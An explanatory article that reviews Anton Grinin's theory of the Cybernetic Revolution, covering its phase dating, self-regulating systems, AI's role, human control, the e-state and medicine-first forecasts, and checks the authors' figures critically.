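# Anton Grinin on the Cybernetic Revolution, Self-Regulating Systems and Artificial Intelligence

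## Anton Grinin and the theory of production revolutions

Anton L. Grinin is a Russian biologist by training who writes about the long history of technology and its possible course over the next hundred years. With Leonid Grinin, and often with Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow, he argues that humanity has twice transformed how it produces things, first by adopting farming and then by adopting machines, and that a third change of the same size has been under way since the 1950s. They call it the Cybernetic Revolution and expect it to end around the 2070s in an economy that runs largely on self-regulating systems, which choose how to operate with little or no human intervention. They see AI as one part of this change and think medicine will be the first field it transforms.

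Grinin holds a PhD in biological sciences. His author page at Sociostudies, which hosts the journals he mostly publishes in, lists him as a senior research fellow at the International Center for Education and Social and Humanitarian Studies and a leading researcher at the Volgograd Centre for Social Research, which Leonid Grinin directs. The author note for *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* on the bookseller Lesehits' site adds a senior research post at the Faculty of Global Studies of Lomonosov Moscow State University. He has written a few articles alone, including one on self-regulation as a trend running through evolution, but nearly all his other work is co-written.

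Three books present the theory. The Grinins published *From Biface to Nanorobots* in Russian in 2015 (a biface is a stone hand axe) and an English monograph in 2016. Springer later published a much longer book by Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2024), *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*, which links the same forecast to the ageing of the world's population.

The English monograph, *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (Grinin and Grinin 2016), is the best place to see how the argument works. Grinin and Grinin set out to find regularities in the history of technology since *Homo sapiens* appeared and use them to forecast the next 30 to 60 years. Chapter 1 tells the history up to the middle of the twentieth century. Chapter 2 describes the traits and "logic" of the Cybernetic Revolution, including the method for dating it. Chapters 3 to 6 cover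 medicine, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics in turn, and the robotics chapter also covers 3D printing, cognitive technologies, transport and energy. An afterword discusses threats and risks. The three appendices cover the rules for dividing history into periods, the mathematics of Grinin and Grinin's own division, and its link to Kondratieff waves, which are proposed economic cycles of about 40 to 60 years. Grinin and Grinin describe themselves as careful optimists and dismiss the futurist Ray Kurzweil's work as boundless optimism without enough scientific grounding.

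### Principles, revolutions and phases

The Grinins define a production principle as a major stage in the development of the world's productive forces. They identify four: hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. They begin the sequence 40,000 years ago, with what they regard as the first indisputable signs of human culture.

The Grinins base their history of the world on production rather than religion or the state because, they argue, new ways of producing create a surplus and let the population grow, and these two changes affect everything else. Other societies can also copy a technique, but not natural abundance or a lucky war. And the whole population uses production technology, including the lower strata, while law, politics and religion are mostly the work of elites. This is a weaker claim than technological determinism. The Grinins write that no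 single factor is absolutely dominant, and they restrict the scheme to world history as a whole, so it explains little about the history of a single country, such as Peru or Poland, without a lot of extra work.

A production revolution is the long transition from one production principle to the next. Many major inventions do not amount to one, mainly because they change only a few branches of the economy rather than the whole. A production revolution also brings in new resources that are renewable or very hard to exhaust and are available to most regions. It raises the productivity of labour, or the yield of land, by orders of magnitude, and the population grows as a result. Harper (2026), reviewing the Springer book in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, gives the example of steam power, which counts as a technical breakthrough when it pumps water out of a British coal mine and as a revolution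 when it is used throughout manufacturing and transport.

By that standard the Cybernetic Revolution does not qualify yet, and the Grinins more or less concede this. They write that its main results still lie ahead, that the essence of any production revolution shows clearly only in its last phase, and that they chose the name "Cybernetic" based on their forecast for that phase. The name has changed between publications. Leonid Grinin's *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History* (2007) called the same upheaval the Information-Scientific Revolution and dated its start to the 1940s and 1950s. Grinin and Grinin's *Macroevolution of Technology* described a Scientific-Information Revolution that would later become a cybernetic one. So when the Grinins reason from the agrarian and industrial revolutions to the present, they assume that the present belongs in the same class, and part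 of their evidence for that is the forecast itself.

Each production revolution has three phases. In the initial phase, a new productive sector appears in one or a few places and exists alongside the old economy. In the modernization phase, the innovations spread and improve, mostly without a fundamental breakthrough, until the expansion starts to saturate and a decisive missing element appears. In the final phase, a new burst of innovation brings the production principle to maturity. The Grinins' favourite example of the missing element is the English cotton industry, a narrow field that was far from the most important one in the early eighteenth century. The need to mechanize spinning brought steam engines, new machines and factory management together into one system.

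The first two chapters of the 2016 book give these dates ("BP" means years before the present):

| Revolution | Initial phase | Modernization phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian | Hoe farming and herding, 12,000–9,000 BP | Spread of farming, new crops and animals, 9,000–5,500 BP | Irrigation and the plough, 5,500–3,500 BP |
| Industrial | Seafaring, trade, water power, manufactories, 15th–16th centuries | Growth of a complex industrial sector, 17th–early 18th century | Machines and steam, 1730–1830s |
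| Cybernetic | Automation, electronics, synthetic materials, 1950s–1990s | Personal computers, internet, mobile phones, 1990s–2020s | Self-regulating systems, 2030s–2070s |

The Industrial row starts the Industrial Revolution around 1450, long before the cotton mills with which many accounts begin. The Grinins take up an older idea, developed by Lewis Mumford, Marc Bloch and others from the 1930s on, that Europe had a technological upswing between roughly 1100 and 1600. They treat the years up to about 1450 as preparation and the rest as the initial phase of a single, much longer Industrial Revolution. This reading of the history is defensible, but their dating method also depends on it, because without it the Industrial Revolution would have no long initial phase to measure.

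### Dating the final phase

The method assumes that the three phases keep roughly the same proportions from one production revolution to the next, even though each revolution runs far faster than the last. If that holds, one can estimate the lengths of the Cybernetic Revolution's other two phases from the length of its initial phase, which is already over.

Appendix 2 divides each production principle into six phases, the first three of which make up the production revolution. It gives the Agrarian Revolution an initial phase of 2,700 years (10,000 to 7,300 BP), a modernization phase of 2,300 years and a final phase of 1,500 years. For the Industrial Revolution, it puts the same three phases at 170 years (1430 to 1600), 130 years and 100 years.

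The Grinins see a regularity in the relative lengths of a production revolution's phases. The ratio of the initial phase to the modernization phase is 1.17 for the Agrarian Revolution and 1.31 for the Industrial Revolution, and the ratio of the modernization phase to the final phase is 1.53 and 1.30, respectively. These proportions are fairly close, although the Agrarian Revolution took about sixteen times as long as the Industrial.

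Now apply it. The appendix starts the Cybernetic Revolution in 1955 and ends its initial phase in either 1995 or 2000. Take the longer version, 45 years:

- With the Industrial ratios, modernization lasts 45 ÷ 1.31, or about 34 years, and ends in 2034. The final phase lasts 34 ÷ 1.30, or about 26 years, and ends around 2061.
- With the Agrarian ratios, modernization lasts about 38 years and the final phase 25, which puts the final phase between 2038 and 2063.

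With the shorter version, 40 years, everything comes sooner. The final phase begins between 2026 and 2029 and is over by about 2050.

The Grinins' published forecast is a rounded and somewhat later version of this. Their long variant has the final phase running from 2040 to 2070, and their short one from 2030 to 2055. The familiar phrase "from the 2030s to the 2070s" therefore seems to combine the earliest start with the latest end. It spans about forty years, while the ratios from completed cases, scaled to the present, give a final phase of only 22 to 27 years. The 2070 end date is also seven to nine years later than the calculated one.

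### How much weight the ratios can bear

Only two production revolutions have been completed. That is enough to suggest a pattern, but hardly enough to establish how much the pattern varies, which a forecaster needs to know.

The appendix tables have four rows and a line of averages, but the two extra rows add little evidence. One covers the hunter-gatherer principle, whose first three phases last 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000 years. The Grinins tied its phases to changes in climate, such as the spread and retreat of the glaciers, because they lacked other information. The other covers the scientific-cybernetic principle, whose later phases are forecasts, and the averages include them. The Grinins built the forecast to match the earlier proportions, so it cannot count as further evidence that the proportions are stable.

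The bigger problem is that the authors set the boundaries themselves, and did so inconsistently. Chapter 1 dates the start of the Agrarian Revolution to 12,000 years ago in one table and 10,500 years ago in the narrative, while appendix 2 gives 10,000. The Industrial Revolution begins in the last third of the fifteenth century in one passage, in the second third in another, and in 1430 in the appendix. The start of the Cybernetic Revolution also varies between 1950 and 1955. Harper's account of the Springer book gives another set of dates for early farming.

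The forecast depends on which of these datings is used. The table below applies the same calculation to several of them.

| Dating used | Phase lengths in years | Final phase, if the initial phase ran 1955–1995 | Final phase, if it ran 1955–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian, appendix 2 | 2,700 / 2,300 / 1,500 | 2029–2051 | 2038–2063 |
| Industrial, appendix 2 | 170 / 130 / 100 | 2026–2049 | 2034–2061 |
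| Agrarian, chapter 1 table | 3,000 / 3,500 / 2,000 | 2042–2068 | 2053–2083 |
| Industrial, starting in 1467 | 133 / 130 / 100 | 2034–2064 | 2044–2078 |
| Agrarian, Harper's summary | 3,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 2022–2048 | 2030–2060 |

The date given for the start of the final phase varies from 2022 to 2053. By the dates in chapter 1, the modernization phase of the Agrarian Revolution is longer than its initial phase, which reverses the proportion that appendix 2 presents as stable. The end of the Cybernetic Revolution's initial phase is just as uncertain, since no particular event in 1995 or 2000 requires placing it there. By the appendix's ratios, each year added to the initial phase makes the revolution end about 2.4 years later.

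An author who already believes that history accelerates, and who rounds dates to keep the calculation manageable, will tend to produce phases that shrink by similar steps. Proportions that stayed similar across a sixteenfold change of speed would be a striking result if someone else had already fixed the dates for another purpose.

The Grinins anticipate part of this objection. They admit that the proportions of the hunter-gatherer phases are random to some extent, since the climate could have changed at other times. But they argue that societies were developing along many separate lines, so a breakthrough that failed in one place could come in another, and that a society needs a more or less definite time to prepare for the next step. This is a reason to expect some minimum delay between breakthroughs, but not a particular ratio.

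The appendix describes its dates as more approximate than those in the main text. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) say that they rounded the early dates up or down "for the calculation's goal". They add that scholars often place the start of farming between 12,000 and 9,000 BP, and that they took an intermediate interval. They are open about these choices, which confirm that the dates used in the ratios are partly a matter of convenience.

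Their most general reply, in appendix 2, is that figures and coefficients "cannot prove too much by themselves", and that a theory on this scale must rest mainly on its empirical basis, its consistency, and its ability to explain the facts better than its rivals. Leonid Grinin had said the same in 2007. That seems right, but chapter 2 of the same book makes a much stronger claim for the theory's forecasting tools, saying that they "prove the scientific nature of this theory".

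There is little outside opinion on the theory. Harper finds the ratios stable enough for "tentative but reasonable forecasts". Komlosy (2025), in *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, admires the breadth of the Springer book but is not convinced that the Cybernetic Revolution must go the way the book predicts. Both reviews appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, a journal that Leonid Grinin co-edits, so neither is an independent test.

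The date is best read as the authors' informed guess, give or take a couple of decades. In its favor, the forecast has stayed consistent since 2007, when Leonid Grinin put the start of the final phase in the 2030s or 2040s. The 2016 book kept that date, and Komlosy reports that the 2024 book again gives the 2030s. Readers will be able to check the forecast by the middle of the century.

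## Self-regulating systems, the place of AI in them and human control

The Grinins forecast that the final phase will be the age of self-regulating systems, which they define as systems that regulate themselves by means of embedded programs and "smart (and other) components". Such a system responds to feedback from its environment and works independently, or suggests alternatives, in a wide range of situations. It can also select the best mode of operation for given goals and tasks. It does all this with "minimal to zero human intervention".

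The definition requires a self-regulating system to hold its rules of behaviour in embedded programs, which excludes a crane worked by an operator. The system must also use feedback, which excludes a traffic light that runs through a fixed sequence regardless of traffic. It must be able to choose between regimes, which excludes a device with only one way of working. The Grinins treat the last condition as a matter of degree. Below full self-regulation they place "controllable" systems, in which an inanimate subsystem has taken over direct control from a person. They put most military robots of 2016 closer to ordinary operated machines, because people steered them remotely. The definition does not require a system to set its own goals, which come from outside.

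The Grinins treat self-regulation as the central trait of the Cybernetic Revolution. Other traits include growing amounts of information, new artificial materials, miniaturization, individualization, energy and resource savings, and voice-controlled devices. The traits support each other. A system that selects its own mode can select the one that uses the least energy, and a 3D printer that selects a program for each order can make a single item for a single customer.

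Saving resources matters most to the Grinins, who argue that living standards cannot otherwise rise for a world population that will grow until at least the 2070s. But self-regulation does not guarantee savings. Driverless cars may use less energy per trip and still raise total energy consumption if people who now take the bus switch to them.

Another trait on the list is control over human behaviour to remove the harm done by the "so-called human factor". The Grinins' example is a car that a drunk person cannot drive.

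### Self-regulation from stars to machines

In *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, Anton Grinin (2016) traces self-regulation much further back. He defines it as a system's ability to preserve its stability and basic parameters while its environment changes, and he finds it in stars, molecules, cells, brains, states and machines.

For Grinin, self-organization is the spontaneous emergence of order from disorder, as when a cloud of gas contracts into a star, and it changes the structure of the whole system. Self-regulation is the wider ability to stay stable, with or without a controller. Self-control is the most developed form of self-regulation, in which the system, usually through a separate control centre, can learn, make decisions and even modify its mechanisms for dealing with its environment.

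Grinin traces the history of self-regulation from stars to technology. A star keeps its size as long as the pressure of hot gas balances gravity, and when its hydrogen runs out it burns heavier elements. No part of the star controls the rest. Chemical systems have no controller either, until RNA and then DNA begin to store instructions that worked before, so that an organism need not find every response by trial and error. Later, nerve cells that were scattered through the body merge into a nervous system, and the brain becomes the first self-controlling system. Beehives, anthills and human states have a similar centre and periphery at a level above the organism. Grinin counts three levels of control in a simple chiefdom, four or five in the most primitive state and more than seven or eight in a modern one. Technology then moves from mechanical to automated, self-regulating and finally self-controlling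 systems, though not every technology has to reach the last stage.

Grinin describes the experiment that produced "Spiegelman's monster", in which a virus's RNA copied itself in a solution of enzyme and free nucleotides, and experimenters kept moving it to fresh solution. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 218 and copied itself extremely fast. This illustrates self-copying well but the preservation of basic parameters poorly, since the molecule lost about 95 per cent of its length. Grinin also suggests that systems escape disorder partly by closing themselves off, but entropy cannot fall in a fully isolated system. His other explanation, that a plant lowers entropy locally and raises it elsewhere, is the standard one.

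The most useful part of the article ranks systems by their level of control. A traffic light follows a preset program. An air conditioner compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference. A searchlight that follows a manoeuvring plane has to keep one changing quantity matched to another. When an "ultrastable" system loses its balance, it changes its internal settings until it finds a stable state. A "multistable" system has too many settings to search at random, so it searches within one group of them at a time. Grinin's example is temperature regulation in warm-blooded animals. Some systems of these last two kinds are self-controlling, meaning that they also learn and make independent decisions.

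The article uses "self-regulating" more broadly than the 2016 book does, and this affects the forecast. In the article's sense, both an air conditioner and a star regulate themselves, while in the book's sense even a thermostat has only "elements" of self-regulation. For the coming decades, Anton Grinin predicts the spread of self-controlling systems, which he defines almost exactly as the book defines self-regulating ones. The forecast therefore concerns a different property from the trend that starts with the stars. A star has no program or goal, and its stability is not evidence of how factories or hospitals will work in the 2040s.

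### AI as a component

The authors have always distinguished AI from self-regulating systems. In the 2016 article, Grinin calls AI the narrower idea and says that most technologies of the Cybernetic Revolution, such as genetic engineering, have nothing to do with it. He does not expect most "intelligent" technologies to become AI either, just as most animals have not evolved towards a human brain.

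Eight years later, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) give AI a much bigger place in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*. They call it a universal technology that is almost an integral part of self-regulating systems, like the engine in a car or tractor. They also compare it to a block that engineers can fit into many systems, like memory added to a computer. But in their view AI does not determine how every self-regulating system works. Their list of such systems includes self-cleaning materials, artificial organs, and genetic systems that switch certain programs of the body on or off.

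The distinction between self-regulating systems and AI holds up, because each can exist without the other. A gene therapy that makes a cell produce a missing protein only when the body needs it would regulate itself without any AI. A language model that drafts a letter on request is AI, but it has no state to maintain and stops when the letter is done. It comes closer to the definition of a self-regulating system when someone builds it into an agent that keeps working towards a goal and checks its own results.

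The comparison to an engine is weaker than it looks, because an engine supplies force while the driver decides where the car goes. In a self-driving car, AI does the driver's part. It reads the road and selects what to do next, which is what makes the car self-regulating. So AI may be only one of many components, but wherever it is present, it is likely to matter most for control.

### Four test cases

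A thermostat has an embedded program, responds to feedback, serves a given goal and needs almost no attention. Grinin and Grinin still don't count it as a self-regulating system, even if it connects to Wi-Fi and learns its owner's habits, because its range of responses is too small. They class it with photochromic sunglasses and memory-foam pillows as merely "smart". But they rate a satellite navigator as highly self-regulating because the number of possible routes is unlimited. This is a poor criterion, because a thermostat with a continuous dial also has unlimited possible settings, and a navigator does only one kind of thing. A better test, from Anton Grinin's ladder, is whether the system can change its own rules when the existing ones stop working. The learning thermostat partly meets this test, and a basic navigator much less so.

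The Grinins name the artificial heart and the medical ventilator as good examples of self-regulating systems because they can regulate several parameters, select a suitable mode and detect a critical situation. Whether they meet the definition depends on the device. An artificial heart does if it speeds up when sensors detect that the patient is climbing stairs, but not if it pumps at a rate fixed by a clinician.

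The self-driving car is the clearest case of a self-regulating system. It has to deal with situations that no engineer listed in advance, and it acts on its choices instead of offering them to a driver. In 2016 the Grinins saw such cars as a forerunner of the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution, but they expected law, fear and cost to slow them down, and doubted that many people would pay for a robot to do what they could do themselves. In 2024 Grinin and colleagues wrote that development had slowed considerably. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the technology works, but privately owned driverless cars remain rare.

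A loan-approval algorithm can run without human intervention, but that alone does not make it self-regulating. Scoring an application and returning a yes or no gives the program no feedback. The feedback comes months or years later, when borrowers repay or default and the bank uses the results to retrain the model. It is also one-sided, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so the system cannot learn from wrong refusals. If anything here is self-regulating, it is the bank and the algorithm together, and they regulate other people's access to money.

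### Who sets the goals and who can step in

The four cases differ more in who has control than in how the technology works.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who can step in | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The occupant | The occupant, at any time | The occupant |
| Artificial heart | Clinicians and the manufacturer | Clinicians | The patient |
| Self-driving car | The passenger chooses the destination; the manufacturer and the law set the driving rules | The passenger or remote staff, often too late to prevent a crash | Passengers and everyone nearby |
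| Loan algorithm | The bank | The bank | Mainly the applicant |

A room's occupant can adjust the thermostat, but a loan applicant cannot adjust the system that assesses the application and may not even know which facts it used. "Minimal human intervention" describes both cases equally well, which is a serious gap in a definition meant to cover administration as well as machinery.

In the 2016 book, human control means that the process runs by itself and people intervene only when it deviates unexpectedly from the set parameters or when the parameters need an important reset. The system should then signal the change and ask for permission, or offer several options. Grinin and Grinin allow such systems to make operational decisions now and expect them to take "responsible decisions" in future.

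This arrangement works only if the person who receives the request can judge it, and the same book gives a reason to doubt that. In its afterword, the Grinins discuss the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that people may come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. They think Joy probably exaggerates, but they take the dependence seriously. They predict that as devices do more of our mental work, our minds will weaken like unexercised muscles, and we will then rely on the devices even more. They imagine future campaigns for "mental gymnastics" such as multiplication tables. If they are right, supervisors will get worse at judging requests as the systems take on harder decisions.

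In 2024 Grinin and colleagues listed areas in which people already let algorithms make final decisions: trading on financial markets, collecting some kinds of legal evidence by camera, recognizing luggage and faces at borders, and granting loans based on indirect signs. They explain that the volume of information and the speed required are too great for a human. That is true of trading in milliseconds, but much less so of mortgages, since applicants can usually wait a day. The authors hope that in most cases AI will only assist with decisions, and they mention the trouble that automation already causes between banks and their customers.

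They object most strongly to giving algorithms "the most important decisions in people's lives", but they do not say which decisions these are or who should determine that. Loan decisions and border checks, which algorithms already handle, may be among them.

Their main reason is that giving AI the power to decide really gives that power to whoever controls the AI. They describe this as the dream of "globalists, politicians and financial tycoons" and cite an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which doesn't prove that anyone has such a plan. The basic point doesn't depend on a conspiracy. An automated loan decision, for example, serves the aims the bank built into it, so an applicant with a complaint should blame the bank rather than "the algorithm".

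### The e-state

Government is the hardest case because people can change banks more easily than states. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2021) argued in *COVID-19 Pandemic as a Trigger for the Acceleration of the Cybernetic Revolution* that the pandemic would speed up both new technology and a change in how states govern. They developed the argument in a 2022 book chapter, *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution...?*

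On the technological side, Grinin and colleagues argue that the pandemic moved money and attention to medicine, biotechnology and AI, and pushed these fields to converge. This shift made the authors more confident that the final phase would begin in the 2030s rather than the 2040s. They cite the new vaccines as an example of faster progress, but their account is unreliable. They write that the authorities essentially removed vaccine testing and that the vaccines' results fell far below expectations. Regulators did overlap and shorten the usual stages, but the main vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Protection against infection faded, but the vaccines prevented millions of deaths.

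On the political side, Grinin and his co-authors describe what they call socio-technical self-regulating systems, which combine AI with other technologies to regulate social and administrative relations. These systems can do some of the work of administrative and law-enforcement bodies. Their 2024 book lists the tasks as control, checking, security, identification and issuing documents. They cite work on vaccine passports, QR-code health systems and China's social credit system.

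The authors then argue that the pandemic created an urgent need to regulate public life, that this need encouraged the development of such systems, and that their use will "almost inevitably" shift social and even political relations towards e-government and then an e-state, or electronic state. In e-government as most people know it, a citizen fills in a form online and an official or a simple rule deals with it. In an e-state, the authors expect the systems themselves to do part of the official's work.

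Other research supports the early steps. *Digital divide, e-government and trust in public service*, a study of Italy, describes how the pandemic made digital technologies increasingly indispensable for access to services. *Vse (Everyone) Online?* follows Russia's digital government portal through the same period. It treats crises in general as occasions for states to try new ways of managing their affairs, and mentions mobile tracking applications among the tools of the pandemic.

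The last step is much less well supported. Governments gave up many of the emergency systems that look most like an e-state: China shut down its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, and the European Union's COVID certificate scheme expired in June 2023. The ordinary habit of dealing with the state online was most of what lasted. *Vse (Everyone) Online?* also gives a reason to distrust the word "inevitably", since it presents digital government as the joint product of developers, officials, legislation and users, any of whom can push it in another direction. The pandemic probably did speed up e-government, as the authors said it would, but it has not shown that e-government turns into an e-state.

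Grinin and colleagues have reason to worry about surveillance. They trace the conflict between privacy and technology back at least to the legal scholar Alan Westin's work in 1966, and argue that better tools for collecting and analysing data have made it more acute. They expect systems of "motivation and control" that make people's behaviour more predictable, and suggest that an ageing and more conservative public may welcome them. HSE University, where two of the three authors work, warned of significant social strain in its summary of the paper.

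Grinin and colleagues' best argument here is about consent. In their 2024 article on AI, they discuss wristbands and Wi-Fi signals that can track a person's movements and emotions, and accept that such devices may be useful as long as people choose them freely. But they point out that the mobile phone also began as a choice, and people now need one even to open a bank account. A device can become compulsory without a law if enough services require it. An e-state could arrive in the same way, without an emergency or a decision to create one.

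The 2016 book recommends setting limits in advance, because it is much easier and cheaper to control something that does not yet exist than something that already earns billions. This is hard to do in a pandemic, when governments need the system within weeks and can easily postpone the review that the Grinins want before its introduction.

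## Forecasts: medicine first, then slower growth

The Grinins expect the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution to begin in some branch of medicine in the 2030s or 2040s and then spread through the economy, much as mechanized cotton spinning once did. They think technology will advance quickly for several decades after that and slow around the end of the century.

### Why medicine comes first

Grinin and Grinin (2019), in *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution*, use the example of the cotton industry to argue that the breakthrough field will be narrow and commercially attractive. They don't say which branch of medicine it will be. It may already exist, perhaps as biomedicine or nanomedicine, or it may form when medicine absorbs another new technology. In Harper's summary, the 2024 book adds that the leading field must supply something people need, make high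 profits, follow wider trends, and have room to grow and combine with other fields.

Medicine meets these conditions easily. Grinin and Grinin (2020), in *Crossing the Threshold of Cyborgization*, put medical services at around 10 per cent of world GDP and expect the growing middle class in poorer countries to spend more on health. According to the 2019 chapter, health care employs 22 per cent of German workers and the car industry 2.3 per cent. But a large sector is not necessarily a leading one. Cotton was a small sector that mattered because machines could multiply what each spinner produced. Health care employs so many people partly because nobody has found a way to multiply what each nurse can do.

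Grinin and colleagues expect medicine to come first mainly because of global ageing. As the share of old people rises, each pensioner has fewer workers to support them. Grinin and Grinin expect governments to respond by raising the retirement age by ten to fifteen years, which can only work if people in their seventies are fit enough to hold a job. Governments will therefore have a strong motive to pay for better medicine, as will older people themselves, and pension funds will have money to invest in it. Grinin and colleagues describe a loop in which better medicine lengthens lives and adds pensioners, which raises demand for more medicine and for robots to do the work that there are too few young people to do.

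Korotayev told IQ.HSE, HSE University's popular-science site, that the number of 80-year-olds would grow a hundredfold between 1950 and 2050. United Nations estimates imply growth closer to thirtyfold. That is still a huge increase, so the demand is real, but it does not guarantee a breakthrough. Rich countries have sought a cure for Alzheimer's disease for decades and spent heavily, with modest results.

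The 2019 chapter also uses patents as evidence, comparing the combined share of medical, pharmaceutical, computer and biotechnology patents with that of the four fields that were largest in 1985, including machine tools and electrical machinery. Harper describes an updated version in which the newer technologies keep gaining while the older ones mostly decline. The comparison favours the forecast because fields chosen for being the largest in 1985 were likely to lose ground afterwards. The rising group also includes computing, so its growth is weak evidence about medicine in particular.

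### Seven fields and a sixth wave

MANBRIC stands for medicine, additive manufacturing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology (with AI) and cognitive technologies. The list has grown over time. Grinin and Grinin (2014), in *The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution*, wrote "MBNRIC", without additive manufacturing. Medicine is supposed to draw the others together because it has a use for each of them:

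| Field | Expected use in medicine |
|---|---|
| Additive manufacturing | Printing tissues and organs |
| Nanotechnology | Particles that attach to diseased cells and help destroy them; tiny sensors |
| Biotechnology | Gene therapy; tissue grown from stem cells |
| Robotics | Surgery, nursing and rehabilitation |
| Information technology and AI | Diagnosis and constant monitoring |
| Cognitive technologies | Brain–computer interfaces that control artificial limbs |

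A biochip is an example of how the fields might converge, because it would need nanotechnology, biotechnology and software. It would be a self-regulating system that sits inside the body, detects physiological changes and responds to them, for example by releasing a drug where the patient needs it.

In *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev mention two ways other forecasters group the technologies, NBIC (nano, bio, info and cognitive) and GRAIN (genomics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology). Neither puts medicine at the centre. AI also has uses in each of the other six MANBRIC fields, so if the leading field is the one that connects the rest, AI is at least as good a candidate as medicine.

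The authors combine this forecast with the theory of Kondratieff waves, in which each wave has an upswing and a downswing and brings its own leading industries. Textiles led the first wave, followed by railways and steel, then electricity and chemicals, then cars and synthetic materials, and most recently microelectronics. Nikolai Kondratieff observed that inventors make an unusual number of discoveries during a downswing, and that businesses apply them on a large scale in the next upswing. The 2014 paper forecasts that the sixth wave will rise from about 2020 to the 2050s and end in the 2060s or 2070s, so its upswing would overlap with the start of the final phase.

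The Grinins expect this overlap to make the sixth wave stronger than the fifth. The upswing that began in 1947 coincided with the start of the Cybernetic Revolution, and the world economy grew faster then than in the upswings before and after it. Their colleague Korotayev is much less hopeful. He told IQ.HSE in 2020 that the boom of the 2030s would not lift the world economy even to the level of the 2000s, let alone that of the mid-twentieth century. He and the Grinins use the same theory, so the theory alone is not enough to predict the size of the boom.

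The waves add little support for the date either. Many economists doubt that they exist, and the authors say that the theory has significant shortcomings. The waves also match the phases only loosely. The 2014 paper pairs the industrial phase of 1730–1830 with waves running from 1760 to 1817.

### Mending the body

Grinin and Grinin define cyborgization as replacing parts of the human body with cybernetic implants. They trace it to a wooden toe made in Egypt between 950 and 710 BC, and joke that anyone with contact lenses is already a bit of a cyborg. They expect it to become a turning point in history comparable to the arrival of farming.

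But they don't expect it to go as far as putting a human brain or mind in an immortal artificial body, as some transhumanists hope. They doubt that a brain could work without a body, since its main function is to control one. Evolution has also balanced the body's parts against each other over millions of years, and it is cheaper to replace a failed organ than a whole body that mostly works. They therefore expect artificial parts to remain "supplementary" and the most common repair to be "mending" with living tissue grown from stem cells.

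This limit seems reasonable for the next few decades. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because costs can fall and only the argument about the brain would rule out full replacement in principle. Their example of a person whose heart was successfully replaced six times is also doubtful, because it closely matches a hoax about the banker David Rockefeller that a satirical website published in 2015.

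### Medicine in 2025 and 2026

Medicine already has some working self-regulating systems. The best example is the automated insulin pump. A sensor reads the patient's glucose level every few minutes and a program adjusts the dose, although most users still have to enter their meals. Gene editing has reached patients too. In 2023 British regulators approved the first medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy they had designed for that child alone in about six months.

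Other parts of the forecast are further off. Surgeons still steer nearly all surgical robots. A team at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that a robot had removed gallbladders without human help, but it was working on organs from dead pigs. An Australian man lived for more than 100 days with a titanium heart before he received a donor heart in 2025. Surgeons still cannot offer patients a laboratory-grown heart or kidney, and no regulator has approved a drug to slow human ageing itself.

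The technologies in the forecast exist, and a few of them work well, but medicine isn't driving change in other industries as cotton once did. It mostly adopts technology developed elsewhere. Technology companies developed language models and the chips that run them for other customers, and hospitals adopted them afterwards. This counts somewhat against the medicine-first claim, but not decisively, because the authors don't expect the breakthrough before the 2030s.

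The rapid progress of AI in the 2020s does not refute the medicine forecast either, because in the Grinins' scheme information technology leads the Cybernetic Revolution through its first two phases, and medicine takes over only in the 2030s or later. AI's progress is harder to reconcile with their view that the present is a period when existing innovations spread and technological growth slows. In the 2020 interview, Korotayev said that experts expected AI breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields. AI has since advanced much more widely.

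The forecast will have failed if self-regulating systems transform offices, transport and factories in the 2030s and 2040s while medicine lags behind. Success will be harder to judge because the authors haven't said which branch of medicine they mean, so they could count almost any large medical advance as the one they predicted.

### The growth curve

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, use the theory's phases to plot a curve of technological growth. They take the starting date of each phase, going back 40,000 years, and define the growth rate as the number of phase transitions per year, calculated as one divided by the length of the phase in years. The first phase lasted 10,000 years, so its rate is 0.0001. The phase from 1730 to 1830 has a rate of 0.01.

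They then fit a hyperbola to these rates:

y = C / (t₀ − t)

Here y is the growth rate in year t, C is a constant, and t₀ is the singular date. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks towards zero and y grows without limit. Exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. On a hyperbola, y increases at a rate of y²/C, so whenever y doubles, it rises four times as fast.

The 2020 abstract reports an R² of 0.99, meaning that the curve accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the rates. The expanded version of 2022 gives two fits:

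| Phases used | Best-fitting curve | Singular date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 completed phases | 1.55 / (2018 − t)^0.9 | 2018 | 0.98 |
| The same 19 and four forecast phases | 3.32 / (2106 − t)^0.98 | 2106 | 0.98 |

The authors then simplify both curves by rounding the exponent to 1. This does little harm to the second curve, but it raises the first curve's estimate for the length of the opening phase of human history from about 9,000 years to nearly 26,000, compared with 10,000 in their data.

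For 1955, 151 years before the singular date, the simplified second curve gives 3.32 ÷ 151, or 0.022 transitions a year. That makes a phase about 45 years long, reasonably close to the authors' figure of 40. For 2105, one year before the singular date, the curve gives 3.32 transitions a year, or a new phase in the world's technology every 110 days, which is faster than any economy could change.

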